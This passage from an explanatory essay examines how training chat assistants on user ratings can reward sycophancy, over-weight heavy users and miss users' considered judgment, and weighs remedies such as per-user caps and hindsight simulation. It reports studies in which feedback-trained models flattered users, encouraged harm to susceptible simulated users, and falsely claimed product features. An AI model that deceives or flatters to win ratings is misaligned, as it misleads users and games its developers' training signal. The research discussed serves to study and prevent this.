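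Standard tests also failed to detect most of the change. Training often made no difference to scores on published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, even when every simulated user was susceptible. When only 2% were susceptible, the trained models scored the same as the original, probably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the models' scores but didn't make them much less harmful in the therapy setting. A developer would therefore need to examine conversations like those in its training data, including ones with susceptible users, and outsiders usually can't see such conversations.

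These 2024 results come from simulated users, and some of the settings favoured the harmful behaviour. The booking tool always failed, and the advice setting assumed that people who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it and then gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They argue that experiments with real users would be costly and could be unethical. They also point to work by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

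They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, among them Chai. This is weak evidence that the training was responsible, because companion apps may attract more lonely and vulnerable people than other chatbots and may have had weaker safeguards to begin with.

### People who use ratings to steer the model

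Some users rate dishonestly. A small group can use ratings to push a model in the direction it chooses, and a single ordinary user may be enough to change what a model tells everyone, as *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports from tests of upvotes and downvotes on small open models. Large developers may already filter their ratings well enough to prevent this in a live product, since they have known about hostile users at least since Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

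Per-user weighting would limit what one busy account could do, but not someone who opens many accounts.

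## Momentary approval and considered judgment

Even honest feedback can mislead a developer, because a thumbs-up records only the user's momentary approval, which is their reaction to a reply as they read it. Their considered judgment is what they would say of the reply after reflection, knowing the relevant facts and how things turned out. This is still the user's own judgment, not an expert's verdict or the developer's idea of what is good for people.

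### What separates them

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her brother. An assistant tells her she was right and drafts an angry message, and she clicks thumbs-up and sends it. Her opinion of the reply may change with time, if she has calmed down by the next morning, or with new information, such as learning that he missed her birthday because he was in hospital. It may also change because of the consequences, if he stops speaking to her, or because she comes to dislike how badly she wanted someone to take her side.

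A person can come to doubt a desire without learning any new facts. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire, such as a smoker's wish that she didn't crave cigarettes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished decision utility, the value that people's choices imply, from experienced utility, how good or bad an outcome feels to live through. Clicking a feedback button is a choice that takes a second, and it reveals little about the weeks after someone has followed an assistant's advice.

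For many requests, the gap between momentary approval and considered judgment is tiny. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula and sees it work will probably think the same of it a month later. The gap is probably widest for advice, emotional support and claims that the user can't check.

Counting every user equally doesn't close it. In the earlier formulas, p_u was the chance that user u approves of an answer on reading it. Let c_u be the chance that the same user would approve on reflection, and suppose the developer wants to serve the typical user's considered judgment. The error in the pooled score then has two parts:

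per-message average of p − per-user average of c = (per-message average of p − per-user average of p) + (per-user average of p − per-user average of c)

In the invented population, the flattering answer scored 73.6% per message and 41.0% per user. If only 30% of users would still approve of it on reflection, the per-message score is 43.6 points too high. Weighting users equally removes 32.6 of those points, but the score is still 11 points too high.

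### How more use can mean less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) begin *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. They argue that online platforms make the same mistake when they treat engagement as proof of what people want, and that even platforms that care only about their users' happiness can make it.

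Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reaches for the next item. "System 2" thinks ahead and asks whether the session is worth the time. The model describes posts and videos, but the items could equally be an assistant's replies. After each reply, system 2 still has something to gain from continuing with probability q. With probability p, the reply hooks system 1 and the user carries on regardless. A reply is worth v on average while system 2 is interested and nothing afterwards, and each one costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. If the user takes part at all, then on average

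replies per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the stretch that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the stretch that impulse adds. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

If q = 0.8, v = 2 and W = 1, the useful stretch averages five replies, each with a net value of 1. The table shows the effect of increasing moreishness, first with reply quality fixed and then with quality rising alongside it (v = 2 + 0.8p).

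| Moreishness (p) | Replies per session | Value, quality fixed | Value, quality rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 75% | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 83% | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |

Sessions lengthen by the same amount in both cases, so a developer that sees only their length cannot tell whether it has made the assistant better or harder to leave. In the fixed-quality case, any further rise in moreishness makes using the product worse for the user than not using it, so the user quits. The developer would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this explains why people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the most active users.

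The label "heavy user" is also ambiguous in this model. One person averages eight replies because of a 75% pull and gets a value of 2 from the session. Another feels no pull but has a longer project (q = 0.875), also averages eight replies, and gets a value of 8. Per-message weighting gives them the same influence over the next version.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove what can happen but do not estimate how often it does. They leave out habits that strengthen with use, and they assume people can correctly predict how much they will get from a visit. They also treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, which not everyone would accept.

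### Engagement against stated preference

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users that tests whether momentary approval differs from considered judgment in practice. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets each person would have seen from Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

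Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. But participants valued the algorithm's tweets only slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how much ratings normally vary), and valued its political tweets less, by 0.18. Its tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

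The gaps in stated value are small, and the participants were crowdworkers who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. They rated each tweet shortly after reading it, so the study compares reflexive use with a deliberate answer but doesn't measure what people would think a week later. A thumbs-up for an assistant's reply falls somewhere in between, since it is deliberate but instant.

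### Flattering advice

Experiments on advice show more directly what momentary approval can miss. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did across advice questions, disputes and harmful plans. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

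The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

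| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. They trusted the model more, and in the real-conflict experiment they were 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

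Participants apparently didn't notice the flattery, and many called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to Stanford's account of the research (2026), the models seldom told users outright that they were right and used neutral, academic-sounding language instead. One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that the behavior seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. A user who takes such an answer for an impartial opinion lacks information needed to judge its worth.

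Cheng and colleagues measured approval straight after the exchange, along with intentions that most people would consider worse. They did not ask participants weeks later whether they thought well of the advice, so their considered judgment has to be inferred. The inference is stronger for the imagined disputes, which many outsiders had already judged, than for the real ones. The researchers heard only one side of the real disputes, and some participants may have been right and so have no reason to regret advice that told them so.

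The experiments also had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. They therefore can't show whether flattery raises ratings or criticism lowers them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that much of the difference comes from criticism lowering ratings. Its participants talked to an ordinary assistant, an objective one, or one of two flattering ones. Satisfaction averaged 4.41 with the ordinary assistant and 3.76 with the objective one, and trust averaged 4.26 and 3.73. The flattering versions did not differ significantly from the ordinary one on either measure. Conversations were about equally long in every group, at 3.3 to 3.6 exchanges, so a developer who tracked only their length would have missed the difference in ratings.

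Praise also seems to put people off beyond a certain point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged replies to personal and workplace conflicts that ranged from critical to extravagantly flattering. They found the replies warmer as they moved from critical to affirming, but in most conditions they found heavily flattering replies less warm. The exception was conflicts in personal relationships, where warmth rose again at the most flattering level. The two studies suggest that training on clicks would penalise heavy flattery and reward agreement that users don't recognise as flattery, which is harder to detect.

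*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), a three-week trial with 1,364 people, found no sign that people tire of flattery. That was one possible explanation for the mismatch between the A/B test of OpenAI's withdrawn update and the complaints about it. Participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. People normally preferred to take advice from close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This small effect appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It came mostly from participants feeling understood, not from growing more certain of their own views.

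### What Claude's users rated highly

Researchers created the flattery in these trials, but *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers and their co-authors, looks for similar problems in ordinary use. It calls a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers measured the potential for each of these. An assistant creates potential for distorted beliefs when it confirms a user's belief in a government plot, for distorted value judgments when it declares a partner "toxic", and for distorted actions when it scripts every message to that partner.

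The team had Claude models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from a week in December 2025. The main classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

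To see how users felt about such conversations, the team took a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall baseline.

In transcripts showing that harm had probably occurred, approval fell well below the baseline when users had visibly acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. Many of these users expressed regret. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But when users had visibly taken on a false belief, approval stayed above the baseline. We would expect this if considered judgment differs from momentary approval because people learn the consequences, since people who have come to believe something false usually don't know that anything went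 wrong.

The comparison has important limits. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and some of the flagged ones ran to hundreds of exchanges, so a thumbs-up may have been for something other than the worrying part. The team also had no way to know whether the same users would have rated a more careful reply just as highly. Topic is unlikely to explain the pattern, which held within every subject area, but people who seek validation may rate more generously whatever reply they receive.

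The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year. The team lists several possible causes, including new Claude models, users who had grown more willing to confide, and a change in who leaves ratings. They did not link conversations to users, so they can't say whether a few heavy users produced many of the flagged ones. That seems possible, because the severe cases often involved people who returned to Claude for one decision after another.

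### Does a reward model pick up the same taste?

Anthropic's team also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to an assistant. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, such as ones where the user asks to be told what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. They generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another Claude model marked the disempowering ones. They then had a reward model pick the best reply from larger and larger sets, to imitate stronger and stronger training.

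If half the replies to a prompt are disempowering, a reward model whose scores don't depend on this will pick a disempowering reply half the time, however many candidates it has. A reward model that always ranks those replies below the others would pick one from four candidates only 6% of the time, when all four are disempowering. Anthropic's standard reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, was much closer to the first. Choosing from more candidates changed the rate of disempowering replies little.

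This result is milder than the thumbs data would suggest. Anthropic's reward model did not strongly favour these replies, so training on a broader standard seems to have weakened any influence of users' approval. But the reward model did not discourage the replies either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that marked the replies sometimes gave different marks to replies with no apparent difference.

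### Heavy use and well-being over four weeks

None of these studies followed the same people for long, but the trial that accompanied Phang and colleagues' work on voice users did so for 28 days. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

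Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month worse off on all four of the team's measures, after adjusting for their starting scores. They were lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale of 1 to 4), saw less of other people (−0.05 on a scale of 0 to 5), and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot (0.10 on a scale of 1 to 5) and more compulsive use (0.04). If these coefficients are per minute of daily use, a participant who used ChatGPT for five more minutes a day than another would score about 0.15 points higher on loneliness and half a point higher on dependence.

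This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers randomised how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about, but let each person decide how long to talk. A breakup in the second week might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for that. Use and loneliness may also increase each other. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so even the slight fall in average loneliness over the month could have come from the season or a holiday.

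Random assignment did affect how long people talked. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day by text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive one. Among people who had spent equal time, voice users were somewhat less lonely and dependent than text users, though the advantage shrank with heavy use. Matching people on time weakens this comparison because it partly undoes the randomisation. Voice lengthened the conversations, so a person who talks for ten minutes by text is more unusual than one who does so by voice.

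The participants were also light users by the standards of the earlier sections, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, with the heaviest averaging under 28. Fang and colleagues warn against reading too much into time alone, citing research in which deeply involved online gamers fared better than lonely people who played casually. A trial that randomly gave some people a daily limit could settle the question for ChatGPT. It would still measure well-being, which is related to considered judgment but not the same, since a person might knowingly accept some loneliness in exchange for help with a degree.

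### The charge of paternalism

A developer persuaded by this evidence might give clicks less weight and try to train for what users would think on reflection. One objection is that this is paternalistic, since a company would be overruling adults about what they like. The developer can observe a user's thumbs-up, but it has to estimate what she would say after reflection with all the facts, and it may mistake its own values for hers.

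A user's considered judgment is not always wiser than their choice in the moment. A man who plans to spend the evening learning Spanish and instead spends it joking with a chatbot has ignored his plan, but the plan may have been too strict. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, he is worse off by definition. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that high ratings for disempowering conversations may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, and that deferring is not a problem in itself. It adds that an assistant that replaces a user's values with its own, however well meant, also disempowers the user.

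The objection is stronger when a company refuses people what they ask for than when it decides how an assistant should behave by default. Even if the assistant isn't trained to praise every manuscript, someone who wants only encouragement for a first novel can still ask for it. Relying on clicks isn't neutral either, because a developer that trains on a user's thumbs-up and ignores the regret the same user expresses the next day has also chosen which of the user's opinions counts.

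How paternalistic it is to correct a user's feedback depends on why her momentary approval differs from her considered judgment. If a customer thanks an assistant for a booking that failed without her knowledge, discounting her thanks doesn't impose anyone else's values on her, because she wanted the ticket. Allowing for what she would think the next morning, when she is calmer, is a little more contentious. The hard case is a user who has all the facts, isn't in a hurry, and likes being flattered. Unless she wishes she didn't like flattery, her momentary approval and her considered judgment agree, and a developer that still refuses to flatter her needs another justification, such as the effect on other people or its own standards of honesty.

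Some would prefer to inform users and let them decide, which respects their choices but may not be enough. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who believed a reply came from an AI rated it lower than those who thought a person had written it, but it swayed both groups equally.

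### Do heavy users know best?

A related objection is that heavy users' feedback deserves the extra weight that pooling gives it. Heavy users have asked an assistant for help hundreds of times and seen the results, while a person who tries it once is guessing. On this view, a heavy user's click already reflects much of what considered judgment would add.

The argument for giving heavy users' feedback more weight is persuasive for tasks whose results users can see. A programmer who has accepted thousands of suggestions knows better than a newcomer which kinds cause trouble later. The argument is much weaker for advice and beliefs, because people learn only from what they notice. Participants in the sycophancy experiments mistook flattery for objectivity, and the users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's help still rated it highly. Heavy users are also the people who kept using the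 assistant, so their satisfaction overstates how well things usually turn out for users.

Even a perfectly informed heavy user can judge only what the product is worth to her, not what occasional users need from it. To test whether experience brings clicks closer to considered judgment, a developer could ask heavy and light users to reassess similar replies a month later and see whose opinions had changed less. None of the studies here did this.

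### Reflective answers have biases too

Asking people for a more considered judgment later doesn't guarantee a better one, because that judgment can be biased towards hearing from people who agree with them. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had seen by how much the participant said they wanted tweets like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

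Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that participants would have welcomed. Many tweets tied because participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent. As a partial fix, the team broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, which made the feed far less hostile without showing people more of their own side. But this relied on the researchers' view that hostility is bad, so it brings back some of the paternalism that asking users was supposed to avoid.

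Hindsight also distorts ratings. Suppose an assistant advises a patient to have an operation with a 95% success rate, and the operation fails. The patient may later call this bad advice, although it was sound given what anyone knew at the time. Knowing the outcome improves people's judgments on average, but it also leads them to penalise good advice followed by bad luck. A developer that collects ratings after a delay to avoid hasty clicks will introduce this error, but can reduce it by averaging over many similar cases.

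People may also want different things from the same assistant, in which case no single considered judgment applies. In a July 2026 letter to *Science* responding to Cheng and colleagues, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University called sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals" (quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says, 2026). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right amount of agreement depends on whether a user wants an adviser, an editor, an assistant or a neutral outsider, and that many people use one system as all of these. The woman who quarrelled with her brother might reasonably want comfort that night and candour in the morning. A thumbs-up on the comforting reply would accurately record what she wanted that night, but a reward model that pools it with everyone else's ratings would also apply it to what she wanted in the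 morning.

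## Ways to correct the signal

A developer that learns from clicks can give heavy users too much weight, and it can mistake a first reaction for a considered judgment. These errors need separate remedies. In the invented population, 20 heavy users who prefer the flattering answer and give 100 ratings each outvote 980 light users who give one each. Collecting the ratings a month later does not change that result if nobody would change their mind in that time. In the second population, where heavy and light users like flattery equally, reducing heavy users' weight does not change the result, even if everyone would regret their click by the next morning.

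The table lists the main remedies, their effect on each error, and the companies that have reported using them.

| Remedy | Unequal weight | Momentary approval | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap or average per user | Corrects it | No effect | OPPO lowers the weight of groups that click most |
| Sampling by type of use | Reduces it | No effect | Meta |
| Reweighting by the chance of rating | Can increase it | No effect | Research on recommenders |
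| Ratings after the outcome | No effect | Corrects part of it | GitHub and Cursor, for code |
| Modelling return visits | No effect | May correct part of it | Synthetic data only |
| Small weight on user signals | Shrinks it | Shrinks it | Meta |
| Written principles | Can override it | Can override it | OpenAI |
| Representative panel | Corrects it | Reduces it | OpenAI, to revise its principles |
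| Veto for expert testers | Can catch the result | Can catch the result | OpenAI has promised it |
| Personalisation | Keeps one user's taste from others | Can make it worse | OpenAI, through settings that users choose |

### Caps and averages per user

The simplest way to limit the influence of heavy users is to keep at most a fixed number of ratings from each person, chosen at random. With a cap of five, heavy users in the invented population supply 100 of 1,080 ratings, or 9% instead of 67%, and the plain answer wins by 59.1% to 44.6%. The plain answer wins with any cap of 24 or lower, so the cap doesn't need to be exact.

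A developer can also keep every rating but divide its weight by the number of ratings that person gave, which produces the per-user averages of 59.8% and 41.0%. One compromise is to count each person in proportion to the square root of their number of ratings. A heavy user with 100 ratings then counts ten times as much as someone with one rating, and the plain answer still wins, by 58.3% to 48.5%.

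Most practical experience with caps comes from research on privacy. Differentially private training limits each contribution and adds random noise, so that the model comes out almost the same with or without a given piece of data. When the guarantee has to cover everything one person contributed, researchers usually have to cap or average each person's data.

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, on emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had written two of the training emails and the busiest had written 5,049. Without added noise, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 23.00 with a cap of two emails per sender, 19.88 with a cap of five and 19.53 with a cap of ten. Raising the cap from five to ten improved perplexity by less than 2%, while cutting it from five to two worsened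 perplexity by about 16%. These figures don't compare the caps with training on the full set of emails, and predicting emails is a different task from predicting approval, but they suggest that a fairly tight cap can do little harm to a model's performance.

Chua and colleagues also tested a method that draws a random batch of users at each training step, takes a few records from each, and averages the resulting adjustments to the model within each user before combining them across users. Because it draws new samples at every step, the method doesn't permanently discard anyone's records.

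*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, suggests starting with a cap equal to the median number of records per user and tuning from there. In a product where most raters click once, the starting cap would be one rating per user. Capping is harder when a record belongs to several people, as a group chat does, because keeping it counts toward each person's cap. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) gives an algorithm for this case that is designed to keep as many records as possible.

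There is little evidence on whether a per-user cap on ratings would change what a chat assistant learns. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares counting every annotator equally with counting every pair of answers equally, using 44 cases from a set of annotators' judgments. The results differed by less than one point in each category. But annotators' workloads probably vary much less than users' activity does, and the comparison concerned summary figures, not a trained model. OPPO's reweighting of clicks on suggested questions is the closest reported use in a product, and it works on groups of users instead of individuals. None of the documents discussed here from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta describes a per-user cap on ratings.

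Some developers may prefer to filter raters by quality. *Users as Annotators* (2025) models how people choose when ChatGPT shows them two answers, then uses that model to estimate how reliable their choices are and filter the data. This removes careless votes, but a careful heavy user who votes 100 times still has 100 votes in the data.

### What a cap costs

A cap of five ratings per person discards 1,900 of the invented population's 2,980 ratings, or 64%. Much less information is lost than that figure suggests, because all the discarded ratings came from 20 people, and the hundredth rating from one person adds little information about anyone else. Jin and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since their model learned more from many users' conversations than from the same amount of data from ten users.

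The discarded data may include requests that hardly anyone else makes. Liu and colleagues found that very active users with unusual tastes were the most useful group to add to a recommender's training data. A developer could keep such users' rare requests as training prompts while capping their ratings and dropping their near-copies. It would have to monitor the prompts as well as the ratings, because correcting only one may have no effect.

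A cap also requires the developer to know who left each rating. Some people use assistants without an account, and Anthropic removes user IDs from feedback before using it. People with several accounts can get around a cap. If each heavy user in the invented population opened 20 accounts and left five ratings from each, their share would return to 67%.

Sampling by type of use doesn't require identifying anyone. *CharacterFlywheel* describes Meta's version, which adjusts a sample to match either the original traffic or target levels for things like purpose, language and conversation length. By Gupta and colleagues' figures for WildChat, cutting fiction from 34% of the sample to 7.1%, its share when each user counts once, would reduce the stories of the busiest 2% of fiction users from at least 27% of the data to about 6%. But those users would still supply more than 80% of the fiction, so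 their taste would still decide what a good story is for everyone else who asks for one.

### Correcting for who rates

Caps deal with people who rate a lot, but not with the difference between the replies people rate and those they ignore. Chen and colleagues list several standard corrections for this in recommender systems, including propensity scores. A propensity, π, is the chance that a given opinion leads to a recorded rating. The developer counts each rating 1/π times:

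corrected approval = Σ (r / π) / Σ (1 / π)

Suppose an assistant sends 10,000 replies and users like 7,000 of them. If they rate 1% of the replies they like and 3% of those they dislike, the developer sees 70 thumbs-up and 90 thumbs-down, an approval rate of about 44%. Counting each thumbs-up 100 times and each thumbs-down 33⅓ times, the inverses of those rating rates, restores the true 70%.

Finding π is hard because it depends on the opinions of people who didn't click. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Marlin and colleagues that asked users to rate randomly chosen items and compared these ratings with the ones people had volunteered. A chat developer could similarly request ratings on random replies, as Chai does, though people can ignore the request.

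This correction can make the problem of heavy users worse. The two users in the earlier example each leave two ratings a month, one after 2,000 replies and the other after 20. Without the correction, they have equal influence. Propensity weights multiply the heavy user's ratings by 1,000 and the other's by 10, which gives the heavy user 100 times as much influence. The corrected score is a better estimate of how much people like the average reply, but it averages over messages rather than users. To serve the typical user, the developer would also have to divide each person's weighted ratings by the number of replies they received.

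Reweighting can't account for people who never rate, because they have no ratings to weight. Another method on Chen and colleagues' list fills in missing ratings with a model's predictions, but the model has to learn from people who do rate. Only another source, such as a survey or an interview, can show whether silent users feel differently. People who have stopped using the assistant are even harder to reach.

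### Asking after the outcome

A persuasive reply has less influence on a rating given after the user has seen the results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that someone rating advice on the spot has to predict how things will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. An assistant can therefore raise its reward by making users expect good outcomes, whether or not the outcomes are good. The researchers trained chatbots on simulated results instead of waiting for real ones.

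With reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, raters no longer have to predict how an interaction will turn out. A user (or a model playing one) talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. Another model then simulates what happens next, and the rater sees that outcome before giving feedback. The simulation does not depend on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating does not improve the chatbot's ratings, even if the simulation contains mistakes.

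In the main test, a chatbot advised shoppers on three products. It could see a table of prices and features, but the shoppers could not. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The researchers scored a purchase that failed the requirement as −1 and no purchase as 0. For a purchase that met the requirement, they divided the lowest price of any suitable product by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the shoppers and simulated the outcomes.

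Training on immediate feedback steadily raised the simulated shoppers' satisfaction while their true scores fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions did.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people recruited online. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

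| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. An A/B test that compared only these immediate ratings would have missed a difference of more than a point shortly afterwards.

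The shopping task suits the method unusually well. Each participant had a single requirement, assigned by the researchers, and the product either met it or didn't. Participants didn't spend their own money or have to live with what they chose. For the woman who quarrelled with her brother, the simulator would have to predict how he would take her message, and a simulator that made relatives too forgiving would teach the assistant that angry messages work. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need more adaptive simulation. Learning to be truthful about products also seems to do little to stop a chatbot agreeing with people. On a public benchmark, a version trained only on shopping made fewer factual errors, but its sycophancy score improved only from 0.685 to 0.667.

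AI companies can measure real outcomes for some uses. GitHub and Cursor already count the AI-written code that programmers keep, which serves as a delayed rating that users don't have to fill in. Advice produces no such record, so a company would have to ask users how it turned out. OpenAI has not published how it measures long-term satisfaction, which it promised to weight heavily after the GPT-4o rollback.

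A survey is the obvious tool, but it is imprecise. Someone who has received 300 replies in a month gives one answer, and the developer has to work out which replies led to it. The survey also reaches only people who still use the product and are willing to respond. Heavy users might answer more surveys or have more conversations to follow up, so the developer would need to cap each user's contribution here too.

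### Reading satisfaction from return visits

Return visits are plentiful, but people may return out of habit or impulse. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes using how long the effect of a visit lasts to separate impulsive returns from forward-looking ones. It builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2.

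Agarwal and colleagues, who worked at Meta, use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and aftershocks. At time t, a user opens the app at the rate

λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s)) ]

The sum runs over the user's past visits, each at some time s, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past visits. On average, each past visit triggers α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness. The βs set how quickly each effect fades, and the model assumes that impulse fades faster.

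Suppose the effect of impulse on return visits decays at a rate β₁ of 2 per day, and the effect of usefulness at a rate β₂ of 0.1 per day. Half of the visits triggered by impulse then come within about eight hours, and half of those triggered by usefulness come within a week. An impulsive session and a useful one may bring people back equally often, but the timing differs. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a developer can recover both effects from the visits alone. In simulations, choosing content by its estimated usefulness served users much better than choosing it for engagement.

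They tested the method only on synthetic data generated from their own assumptions, and they say it doesn't model long-term addiction. It would probably count someone who comes back every evening for a year because a chatbot praises them as satisfied. The method also needs a history of visits to learn each person's tastes, so its estimates should be less accurate for people who visit once a month than for heavy users. Even so, it would improve on counting daily returns, which could rise because of either impulse or usefulness. OpenAI's withdrawn update reportedly did well on that measure.

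### Other rewards beside the clicks

A developer that can't correct the signal can rely on it less. Meta gave hearts a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 in one experiment and kept user signals out of reinforcement learning for its characters. A small weight reduces both errors, but it also reduces the benefit of whatever is useful in the signal.

How small the weight on user ratings must be depends on the other rewards. Suppose a reward model trained on annotators' choices scores the plain answer 10 points above the flattering one, while the pooled ratings favour flattery by 20.3 points. Flattery wins once the ratings carry more than about a third of the total weight. But if the annotators' model scores both answers equally, the ratings decide between them at any weight above zero, and strong training can turn even a small preference into a large change in behaviour. This can happen in practice: in Anthropic's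 experiment, its own reward model neither rewarded nor discouraged most disempowering replies. A small weight is therefore a safeguard only where another reward penalises flattery.

Developers can also check for features that the signal rewards by accident. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta tracks features such as length, number of emojis and stock phrases like "I feel like" in preferred and rejected replies, and again after each stage of training. When a feature appears much more often in the preferred replies, the team treats it as a possible shortcut. Meta also drops comparisons in which the two replies differ too much in length or emojis. This monitoring would probably have caught the assistants that said goodbye too often. It is less suited to detecting agreement that sounds neutral, because no single phrase identifies it.

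### Written principles

OpenAI's Model Spec contains background values and explicit rules, and staff use it as a common framework for training, evaluation and governance, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. In principle, explicit rules can correct both errors, because a rule against flattery applies no matter how many people enjoy flattery or how often they click.

Written rules for a model's behavior have an effect only if the company measures whether its models follow them. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI had no launch test for it at the time. Applying the rules automatically also brings back some of the problem with training on human feedback. For a 2025 study, OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that orders possible replies by how well they fit the rules. The company warned that the rules leave room for interpretation,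 and that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted them.

A company that lets its own rules override users' ratings also has to justify the rules. One response is to ask a wider public.

### Panels with a fixed quota

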